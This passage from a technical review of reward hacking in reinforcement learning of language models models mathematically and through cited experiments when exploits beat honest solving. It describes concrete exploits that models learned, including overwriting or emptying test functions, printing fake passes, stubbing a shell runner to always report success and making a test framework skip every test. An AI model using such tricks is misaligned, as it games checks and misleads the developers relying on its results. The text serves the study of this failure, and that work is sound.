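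This is a clear case of reward hacking under ordinary GRPO updates, but it doesn't show which comparison matters, because both favoured the exploit. Hacks were already more common than correct answers at the start (39.1% of responses against 30.5%), and copying a string is likely to be more reliable for such a small model than making six replacements without an error. A decisive experiment would start with an exploit that is reliable but rare, as in the running example, and measure the success rate of each strategy separately.

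Moya and colleagues also propose an audit-based remedy, in which someone checks whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method estimates which direction makes the audited hacks more common, removes the part that would slow the growth of the pass rate, and subtracts the rest from the update. Starting from the same model, this raised correctness to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited about a quarter. A general guarantee requires some outside information of this kind, because swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" on all accepted answers would change neither the checker's verdicts nor anything else in the training record.

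### Winner-take-all among equally rewarded outcomes

With a reward of 0 or 1, an honest pass and an exploit pass both earn 1. According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), RLVR optimises the total probability of correct answers but doesn't constrain how that probability is divided among them. Plain gradient training usually changes that division noticeably.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model with a separate logit for every possible outcome. If outcome i has probability p_i and advantage a_i, then

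$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j.$$

Two outcomes with the same reward have the same advantage a, so the right-hand side becomes a(p_i − p_j). The more common outcome extends its lead, and the wider difference in probability extends it further. For an exploit pass and an honest pass, a is 1 − J, which gives the three-logit formula from Moya and colleagues. Barzdukas and colleagues call the same effect amplification, but they apply it to whole policies instead of individual outcomes.

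Under these equations, the hacked share in the running example falls from 15% to about 1.8% by the time 90% of attempts pass. If the parameters control only the choice of strategy, the same initial frequencies lead to a model that uses the exploit every time. It also passes 90% of the time, but its hacked share is 100%. At h = 0.005, exploit passes would be more common than honest ones from the start, and the exploit would take over in both cases.

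The collapse onto a few outcomes comes from plain gradient steps on logits, and the amplification behind it disappears under the natural gradient. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the collapse inevitable and independent of the optimisation algorithm, though plain gradient steps are closer to what most developers use.

Language models seem to behave this way in practice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and a program that identifies which solution the model found. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of problem, and its correct answers were less varied after training in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest change was in Python programming, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than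 one way before training and 22 after training with one variant of GRPO.

d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the training dynamics and not to the reward, which is the same for every correct solution. Once a solution becomes rare, it seldom appears among the samples, and its expected contribution to the update approaches zero. All of these solutions were legitimate, but the argument is the same for an exploit that the checker can't tell apart from them. One caveat is that some ways of solving a problem may be more reliable than others. Part of the narrowing could then be selection for success per attempt, and not just the advantage of being common at the start.

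### The hacked share under a penalty for leaving the starting model

Training doesn't always aim only for a high pass rate. With a drift penalty, it maximises

$$J(\pi) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give every output the same probability and grows as they move apart.

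The best possible π has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Treat the probability of each output y as a free variable, with a Lagrange multiplier to make them all add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, where R(y) is the reward. Therefore

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

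With a reward of 0 or 1, the exponential is the same for every passing output, whether honest or an exploit. The optimum therefore passes more often than the starting model but has exactly the same hacked share. Dymetman (2026) shows in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as β approaches zero, this optimum approaches the starting model restricted to its passing outputs. Sampling from the starting model until an attempt passes gives that same distribution without any training.

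GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change this. In Mroueh's formula for the exact optimum of each GRPO round, all passing outputs get the same factor, which depends on the previous pass rate. The hacked share therefore stays at the reference model's value in every round.

For an exploit with w = 0.01 and e = 0.9, this share depends on difficulty as follows:

| Honest success rate h | Honest passes per 10,000 attempts | Exploit passes per 10,000 attempts | Hacked share |
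|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8,910 | 90 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 4,950 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | 495 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.009 | 89 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.0005 | 5 | 90 | 95% |

The counts are for the starting model, and the last column also holds after training to the exact optimum. Consistent with the incentive argument, harder tasks have a higher hacked share, but the rise is smooth, even at h = e. Each tenfold fall in h multiplies the ratio of exploit passes to honest passes by ten. The exploit's share rises only because honest passes become rarer. The penalty's strength affects the pass rate but not the share. With β = 0.2 and h = 0.05, for example, training raises the pass rate from about 6% to 90%, and 15% of the passes are still exploits.

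This result requires a model that can raise the probability of every passing output by the same factor. If only the choice of strategy is adjustable, an honest pass can't become more likely without honest failures becoming more likely too. Let w₀ be the starting model's exploit attempt rate. The best w under the same penalty then satisfies

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{w_0}{1-w_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{e-h}{\beta}\right).$$

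The threshold at h = e reappears. With β = 0.2, the exploit attempt rate rises from 1% to 41% and the hacked share from 15% to 93%. With β = 0.1, the attempt rate reaches 98%. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the runner-up's by enough relative to β, the penalised optimum puts almost all of its probability on the best strategy. A fixed KL penalty therefore can't always prevent a reliable exploit from becoming the dominant strategy.

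Moya and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They show that a KL penalty limits how far the frequency of hacks can move from its starting value, but does not determine whether it rises or falls. For the running example with β = 0.2, their limit is greater than 1, so it allows any change in the frequency.

It is unclear how close real training comes to the exact optimum. Dymetman argues that language models often can't represent it, because they generate text one token at a time and would have to coordinate those choices to keep the passing outputs in the right proportions. Concentrating on a few outputs that pass is much easier. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which pass if the first symbol equals the last. The toy model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no record of the first symbol when it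 chooses the last. It can still pass by repeating a single symbol. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The exact optimum for a very weak penalty would have given about 49% to the six passing sequences with a different middle symbol, such as 010.

Even a version of the toy model that could represent the optimum collapsed under weak penalties, because the steep early gradient drove it towards a single passing output before it got near the optimum. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the problem, so the result depended on where training started as well as on the objective. In both versions, the passing outputs that gained most were ones the model could easily learn to produce every time. In a coding environment, the empty test function is probably one such output.

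## When honest ability improves during training

The two-strategy model holds h fixed, but in a real run, rewarding honest passes also makes the trained model a better programmer, so h can rise. If h rises above e before the exploit becomes common, training starts to favour honest solving, and a forecast based on the starting success rates is wrong.

### A race between skill and the exploit

The simplest way to let h improve is to give it a logit of its own, s, just as w has the logit z. This extension is only an illustration, not a published model. The expected reward is still (1 − w)h + we, and its two derivatives are

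$$\frac{dJ}{ds} = (1-w)\,h(1-h), \qquad \frac{dJ}{dz} = w(1-w)(e-h).$$

The first, the push on skill, contains the factor 1 − w because the model practises honest solving only when it attempts it, and the factor h(1 − h) because a model that almost always fails has few successes to learn from. The second is the familiar push towards the exploit.

The table uses the same exploit as before (e = 0.9 and w = 0.01). The last column comes from solving both equations over time.

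| Starting h | Push on skill | Push towards the exploit | Highest exploit attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.0084 | 1.25% |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.0088 | 11% |
| 0.008 | 0.0079 | 0.0088 | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0089 | over 99.99% |

The exploit takes over only in the last two rows, although h starts far below e in every row. With fixed success rates, it would take over in all of them. Starting from h = 0.05, the model learns to solve the task 90% of the time while the exploit attempt rate rises from 1% to only 1.25%. After that, h is above e and the attempt rate falls.

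Skill wins roughly when h exceeds w·e. While h and w are both small, h grows at a rate of about h² and w at a rate of about e·w². Both therefore stay low for a long time and then rise sharply, after a time of about 1/h for skill and 1/(w·e) for the exploit. With h = 0.05 these times are 20 and 111, and with h = 0.001 they are 1,000 and 111. The threshold w·e is 0.009 here, a hundred times lower than the threshold h = e. It is also the point at which the two pass frequencies are equal, so comparing them does matter once honest ability can improve.

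The estimate assumes that the model gains skill as readily as it switches strategy. If skill responded ten times more slowly, h would have to exceed about 0.09, and the model in the first row would fall short. Learning a new algorithm is probably slower than learning to add two lines, so the true boundary could be well above w·e.

An exploit that never fails has a higher expected reward than honest solving however good the model gets, but its advantage, 1 − h, shrinks as h rises. If training starts at h = 0.05 and w = 0.01, the exploit attempt rate is still only about 1.4% when h reaches 0.99, and by then training barely pushes the model towards the exploit.

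### Recoveries below the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing experiments include a race of this kind. Nine pairs of runs had a ratio r·h/b below 1. In each pair, the lottery run, where the chance of reward was fixed, collapsed into bluffing. Only two of the nine runs with the real checker collapsed. Five ended at least 60% honest, and the other two ended in between.

In the four checked runs with a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest answers first fell to between 6% and 48%, then climbed back to between 68% and 85%. The success rate of honest answers rose from 0.77 to about 0.87 over the same period, which lifted the ratio above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov checked whether the model had just stopped attempting the problems it used to fail. This accounted for about one point of a 12-point rise in the success rate during training, and real improvement accounted for about eleven.

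Runs recovered only in a narrow range of starting ratios. One of two recovered at 0.93, and none did at 0.80. The main reason is probably that the honest success rate levelled off near 0.87. If it can't go higher, the ratio can grow by only about 13%, and a run that starts below about 0.88 can never reach 1. The same limit applies to hard programming tasks. An exploit that works 90% of the time will eventually displace honest solving if the honest success rate levels off at 80%, even if skill grows quickly at first.

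They also built a simulation in which honest answers improve faster the more often the model gives them. Before doing three runs on a harder version of the task, with a ratio of 0.92, they recorded the simulation's forecast that each run had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None recovered. The share of honest answers fell to between 4% and 15%, then rose to between 20% and 47% by the end, while the lottery runs ended at practically zero. So improvement helped, but it came too late for the model to recover within 160 steps.

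Bottman and Oblomkov got a different result when they built the model's skill first. They trained the same model by rewarding only valid proofs and lists, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77, and then switched to the payoffs under which it had previously learned to bluff. All three runs stayed at least 67% honest. Putting easy problems first does not always help, however, and hacking started earlier with that ordering in experiments by Deng and colleagues. That ordering leaves the loophole open, whereas Bottman and Oblomkov's first phase removed the reward for bluffing.

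### Lock-in

If the exploit becomes more common than honest solving, it also slows honest learning. At w = 0.99 the push on skill is 99 times weaker than at w = 0.01 for the same h, because only one attempt in a hundred is honest. About 85% of groups of sixteen then contain no honest attempt. This feedback is separate from the hack bias that Moya and colleagues describe, which grows because exploit passes make up more of the reward. Here, honest learning slows because the model gets too little practice at the task.

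In principle, the exploit's lead can still be temporary. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* argues that policy gradients first reinforce likely but inferior answers and neglect rare better ones, and that longer training may reverse this once the likely answers stop gaining probability. The 2025 paper treats a simplified case with a few possible actions, and the skill model behaves similarly. As long as w is below 1, h keeps rising and eventually passes 0.9. But starting from h = 0.008, reaching that level takes thousands of times as long as the exploit took to become dominant, and no real run would last that long. In theory, the natural gradient, which corrects for how rarely the model tries something, would largely remove the delay. In practice, no such correction helps if the model never attempts an honest solution during training.

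The closest evidence from programming is in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026). Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models could overwrite the test function but were not told to. In roughly the first ten steps, they often replaced the tests but seldom passed, because their own programs failed the new tests. The models then went back to honest attempts until about step 25, but few of those passed either. They finally replaced the tests again, this time with print statements that could not fail. Both models followed this pattern with all five random seeds.

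To describe this, the two-strategy model must let e rise as well as h, because the models' first exploit attempts were poor and later ones almost always worked. If e had its own logit, training would push that logit up in proportion to w·e(1 − e), so a model that tried the exploit more often would also get better at it faster.

Wu and Tang tested whether scarce honest reward caused the return to hacking. When they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer problems, still went back to the exploit. They also limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update, with limits from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. Hacking returned sooner in both models when the limit was lower. This is good evidence that honest passes suppress the exploit. It doesn't show how much of the effect comes from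 improving skill, because discarding correct programs also weakens the reward for choosing to solve honestly.

After training with the loophole, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the LeetCode test problems when it could no longer change the tests, compared with 15.2% after training without the loophole. It may have scored lower partly because it had learned to write fake tests and hardly attempted solutions. On HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, the gap was much smaller (57.3% after training with the loophole and 68.2% without), which suggests that the model could still program but had stopped attempting solutions to problems like those in training.

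The same problem occurred in *Kevin*, a project that trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors. Its small early models often copied the reference program they were supposed to improve on. According to the 2025 paper, those copies were probably the only attempts that earned any reward, and GRPO's normalisation then reinforced them disproportionately. The developers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, which raised honest ability at the start, but they still saw hacks and also had to tighten the checks.

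Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found lock-in outside programming. Language models trained to move around small grid worlds settled on strategies that earned reward early, before finding the safer behaviour the designers wanted. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration and a bonus for varied actions didn't solve the problem. But in some of these worlds the training reward left out the safety goal, so more practice might not have corrected the behaviour.

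### The hidden-keyword experiments

The Prime Intellect study from May 2026 varied task difficulty directly. It trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, for 100 steps on short writing tasks. One task asked for a text about the benefits of exercise that met nine rules, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. A program scored how well the text followed the rules. This was the visible reward, V. The training reward also included a hidden reward, S, which was 1 if the text contained an unrelated word such as "silver" and 0 otherwise:

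$$R = (1-\lambda)\,V + \lambda\,S,$$

where λ is the weight of the hidden reward. The prompt never mentioned the word, so the model could discover its value only by happening to use it.

In one set of runs, Prime Intellect measured how the rewarded word's initial frequency affects the speed of hacking. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest with no other rules, and each run rewarded a different word.

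| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to be amplified, though rarer hacks take longer. The table supports this for words that the model uses at least occasionally. But all six percentages are multiples of 1/640, so the figures for Tuesday, copper and ocean are probably based on one, two and three stories, respectively. Their true frequencies could easily be in a different order.

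The words also differ in how well they fit into the stories. Copper can appear in a forest story as a copper key, while rewarding Tuesday changed the stories and made words such as "iron" and "seven" more common. In the coding runs of Deng and colleagues, a model that hacked more often at the start sometimes took much longer to start hacking most of the time. Initial frequency therefore helps predict when a hack takes over, but it isn't enough on its own.

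The hidden reward's variance within groups of attempts peaked within two steps of the word reaching half of the texts. This is expected, because a reward of 0 or 1 has variance w(1 − w), where w is the share of texts containing the word, and this variance is largest when w is one half. The factor w(1 − w) also makes an exploit's rise slow at first.

A second set of runs kept "silver" as the hidden word and changed how hard the visible reward was to earn.

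| Visible reward | Its course during training | Steps until half of the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one rule | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Hacking was fastest when the visible task was out of reach and slowest when the model could gradually improve at it. The small differences may not mean much. In a separate experiment on prompts, a run without extra instructions took 64 steps, which suggests that similar runs can differ by several steps. The gap between 38 and 77 steps is harder to explain by this variation.

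In another run, Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", which "silver" breaks. The model used "silver" even more readily. Prime Intellect attributes this to the rule making the visible reward harder to improve, because many ordinary words contain a "v". Breaking one rule may also lower the visible reward only slightly, by at most a tenth of its maximum if the score is an average over ten rules.

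### Why very easy tasks also led to hacking

Prime Intellect describes the two rewards as competing for the update. GRPO's advantage formula shows one way this can happen. If every text in a group has the same visible score, that score cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean, and only the hidden reward is left. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels λ as well:

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(S_i-\bar S)}{\lambda\,\sigma_S} = \frac{S_i-\bar S}{\sigma_S}.$$

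Here S̄ and σ_S are the mean and standard deviation of the hidden reward in the group. The hidden word now determines the whole update, no matter how small its weight is or whether the visible scores are all 1 or all 0.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and one text in a hundred contains the word. In a large group with identical visible scores, using the word earns an advantage of about 10. If the visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.15, independently of the word, the word contributes only about 0.7, because the denominator is much larger. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the word's average push would be equally strong on every version of the task. Differences between versions would then have to have other causes, such as noise, the optimiser's own rescaling or a conflict between the word and the rules.

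With only a pass-or-fail reward, neither extreme would have produced any learning. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) treats this as an obstacle to learning hard problems, but this also means a model can't learn an exploit from an impossible task unless the exploit sometimes passes.

Prime Intellect's results on easy tasks don't carry over to a flawed checker. The hidden reward is added to the visible one, so a text can follow every rule and still gain λ by including "silver". If the word doesn't interfere with the rules, the gain is the same at every level of difficulty. An exploit of a pass-or-fail checker replaces solving the task, so it gains e − h, which is large on hard tasks and zero or negative when h is 1. The results on hard tasks do carry over, because an exploit that passes earns much more than honest attempts that almost never pass.

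Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a case that connects the two situations. A model can pursue a main reward, such as a correct answer, which it earns with probability ρ, or a side reward, such as a short answer, which it always earns. The probability that one response earns both is η. If the two rewards have equal weight and pay 1 each, the side strategy's advantage in expected reward is

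$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho).$$

When no response can earn both, η is 0 and this becomes 1 − ρ, which equals e − h if the exploit always works. Because ρ is constant, the honest strategy can't overtake the side strategy by improving, and Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update leads to the side strategy from any starting point.

In their experiments, lowering the side reward's weight only delayed the collapse. Giving it only for correct answers worked much better. When the side reward was for brevity, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of problems within four tries under this rule, compared with 22% when they added the two rewards together.

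### Tasks the model already solves

When every attempt at a task passes, the reward produces no update from that task, and training can reach this point early. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports experiments in which rewards based only on the outcome reached their maximum within a few steps and then provided almost no useful signal. Nothing then selects against an exploit. If the model overwrites the tests in 1% of attempts and solves the task in the rest, and all of them pass, the update from that task doesn't change how often the model overwrites the tests.

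Moya and colleagues' equation gives the same result, because the rate of change of the log odds of exploit passes contains the factor J(1 − J), which goes to zero as the pass rate J approaches 1. A drift penalty doesn't remove the exploit either, because the exact optimum under the penalty keeps the starting model's odds between equally rewarded responses, as *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) also notes.

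An exploit that sometimes fails does decline on a solved task, but slowly. With e = 0.9 and h = 1, halving an attempt rate of 1.25% takes about twenty times as long as it took the model in the first table to improve from 5% to 90%. Even a strategy that has disappeared from the samples can come back. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs, training with a high reward for honest answers had made bluffs so rare that none appeared in the first ten steps after they lowered that reward. Bluffs then rose to about 8% of answers, but declined again because honest answers still received more reward.

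Tasks that the model almost always solves can also favour the exploit. By Mroueh's formula, if fifteen of sixteen attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of about +0.26 and the one failure gets −3.87. If honest programs occasionally fail and the exploit never does, only honest attempts receive that large penalty. The average push towards the exploit is still small, because the two success rates are close. But the exploit can become more common on harder tasks in the same run, and the tasks that the model already solves do little or nothing to reverse this.

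## Sparse rewards and whether the exploit is ever sampled

A model learns only from the attempts it makes, so training can't reinforce an exploit it never tries, even one that would pass every time. If all its honest attempts fail too, it learns nothing from the task. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, won so rarely that many groups of games contained no win, and that it needed fine-tuning on example games before reinforcement learning could help.

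Mroueh's proof that GRPO raises the pass rate assumes that the rate starts above zero. Each round of this idealised training multiplies an output's probability under the reference model by a positive factor, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Any pass rate above zero can grow very quickly. Even with a strong drift penalty (β = 1), the formula takes the pass rate from 0.1% to almost 100% in a single round. Real training is much slower because it takes small steps based on few samples.

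A language model gives every token some probability, so it could in principle produce any exploit, but the sampling settings can rule some out. Deng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely. They also used top-p sampling, which kept only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Suppose the token that begins an exploit has a probability of 1% and a single alternative has the other 99%. The temperature lowers the 1% to about 0.14%, and top-p sampling then removes the token. Their models did find the exploit, so at least one sequence of tokens leading to it must have survived both steps. An exploit that can't be sampled at first can also become possible later, because updates on other attempts change the same parameters.

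### How long discovery takes

Let f be the frequency of exploit passes among all samples, which is w·e in the two-strategy model. If the attempts are independent, a group of n contains at least one exploit pass with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

The table below also gives the expected wait for the first exploit pass, assuming 2,048 attempts per training step (for example, 16 attempts at each of 128 problems).

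| Frequency of exploit passes | Chance in a group of 16 | Chance in a group of 64 | Expected steps to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 47% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.64% | 5.4 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 0.0064% | about 490 |

An exploit that passes once in a thousand samples is missing from almost every group but appears in most steps. At one in a million, when a run finds the exploit depends mostly on luck. A tenth of runs would sample it within about 50 steps, and another tenth would still not have sampled it after 1,100.

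The number of attempts in a run therefore sets a practical limit on how rare an exploit can be and still be sampled. Prime Intellect concluded that hacks have no "rarity floor", but each of its runs had only 12,800 attempts (100 steps of 128). A word that the model used in one text in a million would have had about a 1% chance of appearing in such a run.

It is hard to tell in advance which side of this limit an exploit is on. If 10,000 test attempts contain no exploit, the true frequency could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the usual 95% bound. At that frequency, a run with a million attempts would contain about 300 exploits.

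EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to estimate such frequencies more efficiently. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of some types of exploit and tested it on others as training progressed. At the first checkpoint, the model produced only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. Four types didn't appear until at least checkpoint 25, and these tended to be the more complicated ones.

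Importance sampling took less compute. The researchers gave the model a few opening words of reasoning that tended to lead to an exploit, counted how often it then exploited the checker, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. At the first checkpoint, this estimate of the exploit rate was about 100,000 times too low.

The estimate failed because the early exploits didn't begin with reasoning about exploits. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning for 35 of the 56 exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, only a sixth of the exploits lacked such words. The model apparently found exploits by accident before it pursued them deliberately. The training was supervised fine-tuning, and the problem descriptions contained hints about the exploits, so the frequencies themselves may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

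Exploits are easier to discover when a model can stumble on them by accident. In the LeetCode environment, a model could write its own `run_tests()` as a sincere test of its program, using two examples from the prompt. If the program passes those two, the checker rewards it even if it would fail the real tests. Training then makes the model write such tests more often, and among these attempts, those with the weakest tests pass most often. The model could therefore reach the empty test function through small changes that are each rewarded, without having to come up with the idea of cheating all at once.

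### The update from a lone pass

Suppose a group of eight attempts contains one pass, and it is an exploit. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and gives each of the seven failures about −0.38. If four of the eight attempts had passed, each pass would have received 1.0. Without division by the standard deviation, the single pass would receive 0.875, and each of the four passes would receive 0.5.

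In Bay and Yearick's formula, the size of the whole group's update scales with σ, which is 0.33 for one pass and 0.5 for four, so a single pass doesn't produce an unusually large update. But when the only pass is an exploit, the entire update moves the model towards the exploit and away from the seven honest failures, since there is no honest pass to reinforce.

In the two-strategy model, honest passes can suppress the exploit only in groups where it appears. Each honest attempt moves z down by w times its advantage, and the advantages in a group add up to zero, so a group of only honest attempts leaves z unchanged however many of them pass. When a group contains an exploit, honest passes raise the baseline and so reduce the exploit's advantage. In a real model, honest passes can also make the exploit less likely directly, because the parameters control more than the choice of strategy.

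The effect of this competition depends on group size. Suppose an exploit always works and the model tries it with a small frequency f. In groups of 16 with no honest passes, a lone exploit has an advantage of 3.87, and the average push on z per group is about 3.9f. If half of the honest attempts pass, the exploit's advantage is only about 1 and the average push is about f. In groups of 64, the push rises to about 7.9f with no honest passes but stays near f when half of the honest attempts pass. Without division by the standard deviation, the push with no honest passes is only about twice the push when half of the honest attempts pass, whatever the group size.

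Larger groups speed up an exploit's early growth on hopeless tasks because a group of 64 is almost four times as likely as a group of 16 to contain the exploit, while the resulting update is only about half as large. This may partly explain why Deng and colleagues saw hacking start earlier with more attempts per problem.

One pass is rarely enough to make an exploit common. Suppose the exploit starts at one in a million attempts, the model makes 2,048 attempts per step, and each time the exploit passes the checker it becomes 10% more likely. The first pass takes about 490 steps on average, and the second another 445. Reaching one in a thousand takes 73 passes, or about 5,400 steps. If each pass doubled the frequency instead, it would take ten passes and about 980 steps. For a very rare exploit, the size of the update therefore matters almost as much as the initial frequency.

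Failed exploits are also penalized less on hard tasks. If a model tries to replace the tests but makes a mistake, and no other attempt in its group passes, GRPO makes no update. If one honest attempt out of eight passes, the failed exploit gets an advantage of −0.38. On an easy task where the other seven attempts pass, it gets −2.65. The model can therefore keep trying a flawed exploit for much longer on hard tasks, which gives it more chances to find a version that works.

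### Rewarding at least one pass in K attempts

Researchers often judge a model by pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts at a task passes, and some algorithms train for it directly. If each attempt passes with probability p, pass@K is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, build on earlier work to show how this changes the gradient for each task:

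$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}K = K(1-p)^{K-1}\,\nabla p.$$

The direction is the same as for the ordinary pass rate, and only the weight differs. The factor (1 − p)^(K−1) is the probability that K − 1 other attempts all fail. With K = 8, a task the model passes 1% of the time gets a weight of about 7.5, and one it passes half the time gets 0.06. The weight is above 1 for pass rates below about 26% and below 1 for higher ones.

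The next table applies this to the earlier exploit, which works 90% of the time and which the model tries in 1% of attempts.

| Honest success rate h | Push towards the exploit, ordinary reward | Push towards the exploit, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.0005 | practically 0 |
| 0.50 | +0.0040 | +0.0002 |
| 0.05 | +0.0084 | +0.044 |

The threshold on each task is still h = e, but the push towards the exploit is now almost 190 times as strong on the hardest task as on the middle one, up from about twice as strong. The easy task, the only one that discourages the exploit, now contributes almost nothing. If a training set mixes easy and hard tasks, a pass@K objective can therefore change the net effect from discouraging the exploit to encouraging it.

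Algorithms have to estimate these weights from the group. One variant that Thrampoulidis and colleagues derive multiplies each passing attempt's GRPO advantage by the estimated probability that K − 1 of the other attempts would all have failed. For K = 4 and a group of eight, a lone pass keeps its full advantage of 2.65. When four attempts pass, each keeps 4/35 of its advantage, or about 0.11.

Ordinary GRPO already favours hard tasks to some extent. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, for large groups and without clipping, dividing by the standard deviation is equivalent to maximising 2 arcsin(√p) instead of p. This function is steepest near 0 and 1, with a slope of about 32 at p = 0.001 compared with 2 at p = 0.5. Unlike pass@K, this objective also gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always passes.

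Their analysis assumes that a passing answer is correct. Under that assumption, giving extra weight to rare passes is a sensible way to help the model learn what it can barely do. But if the checker is flawed, a rare exploit on a task with no honest passes gets the same extra weight.

### Exploits that emerged without help

Qwen3-4B found the overwritable test function in the LeetCode environment without being told to look for it. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of attempts. During GRPO training on medium and hard problems, it started hacking regularly within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of the 200-step runs, it was hacking on about 79% of test problems, while the same training without the loophole left the rate near zero.

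Each step had 256 attempts, so at the initial rate the model would have tried the exploit about once every four steps, or some 18 times in the first 80 steps. The delay was therefore not due to a failure to sample the exploit, and most of it probably came from the slow early growth that the factor w(1 − w) predicts.

Chance still affected when hacking became common. Deng and colleagues repeated eight versions of this training ten times each with Qwen3-4B and recorded when hacks first made up at least half of the attempts in a step. When they randomly split each version's ten runs into two sets of five, the median onsets of the two sets differed by 24% on average, and by 45% for the version that left the most hack-prone problems until last. That ordering makes early exploits rarer, so luck probably has more influence on when hacking starts to grow.

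Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two much larger open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of flawed coding environments. Both models found some exploits fairly easily without being given any information about them. In one environment, the researchers had varied the tests so that no single trick would work on all of them. GPT-OSS still found one that did, which was to replace the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success.

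To help the models explore, Yudelson and Ivanov used a curriculum, changed the mix of environments as the models mastered some of them, and left out the drift penalty. But Kimi never found an exploit on a set of software-repair tasks called SWE-Fixer, where GPT-OSS learned to make the test framework skip every test. Kimi was less likely to hack at the start, and they also had trouble finding good training settings for it, so either could explain why it never found an exploit.

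### Exploits that came slowly or needed planting

EleutherAI had much less success with its collection of 26 exploit types. It trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with one or several attempts per problem and varied the mix of exploits and the training settings. Unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits, they learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward.

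Even that slow rise overstated the amount of deliberate hacking. EleutherAI measured the gap between the rewards given by the flawed checker and a secure one. Honest programs also add to this gap when they contain bugs that the flawed checker's tests miss, and such programs accounted for many of the apparent hacks.

Both models were larger than the one that learned to overwrite `run_tests()` and came from the same family. A major difference was how widely each exploit worked. In the LeetCode environment, the same two lines of code pass on every problem, so each success makes the model more likely to use them on every other problem. Each of EleutherAI's checkers had only one intended flaw, which the model had to identify from a hint hidden in the problem description. An exploit that worked on one problem would fail on most others.

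To study how learning to hack affects a model's behaviour in general, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave their models knowledge of the hacks before or during reinforcement learning. Yudelson and Ivanov mention reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, very rarely found the hacks without this help.

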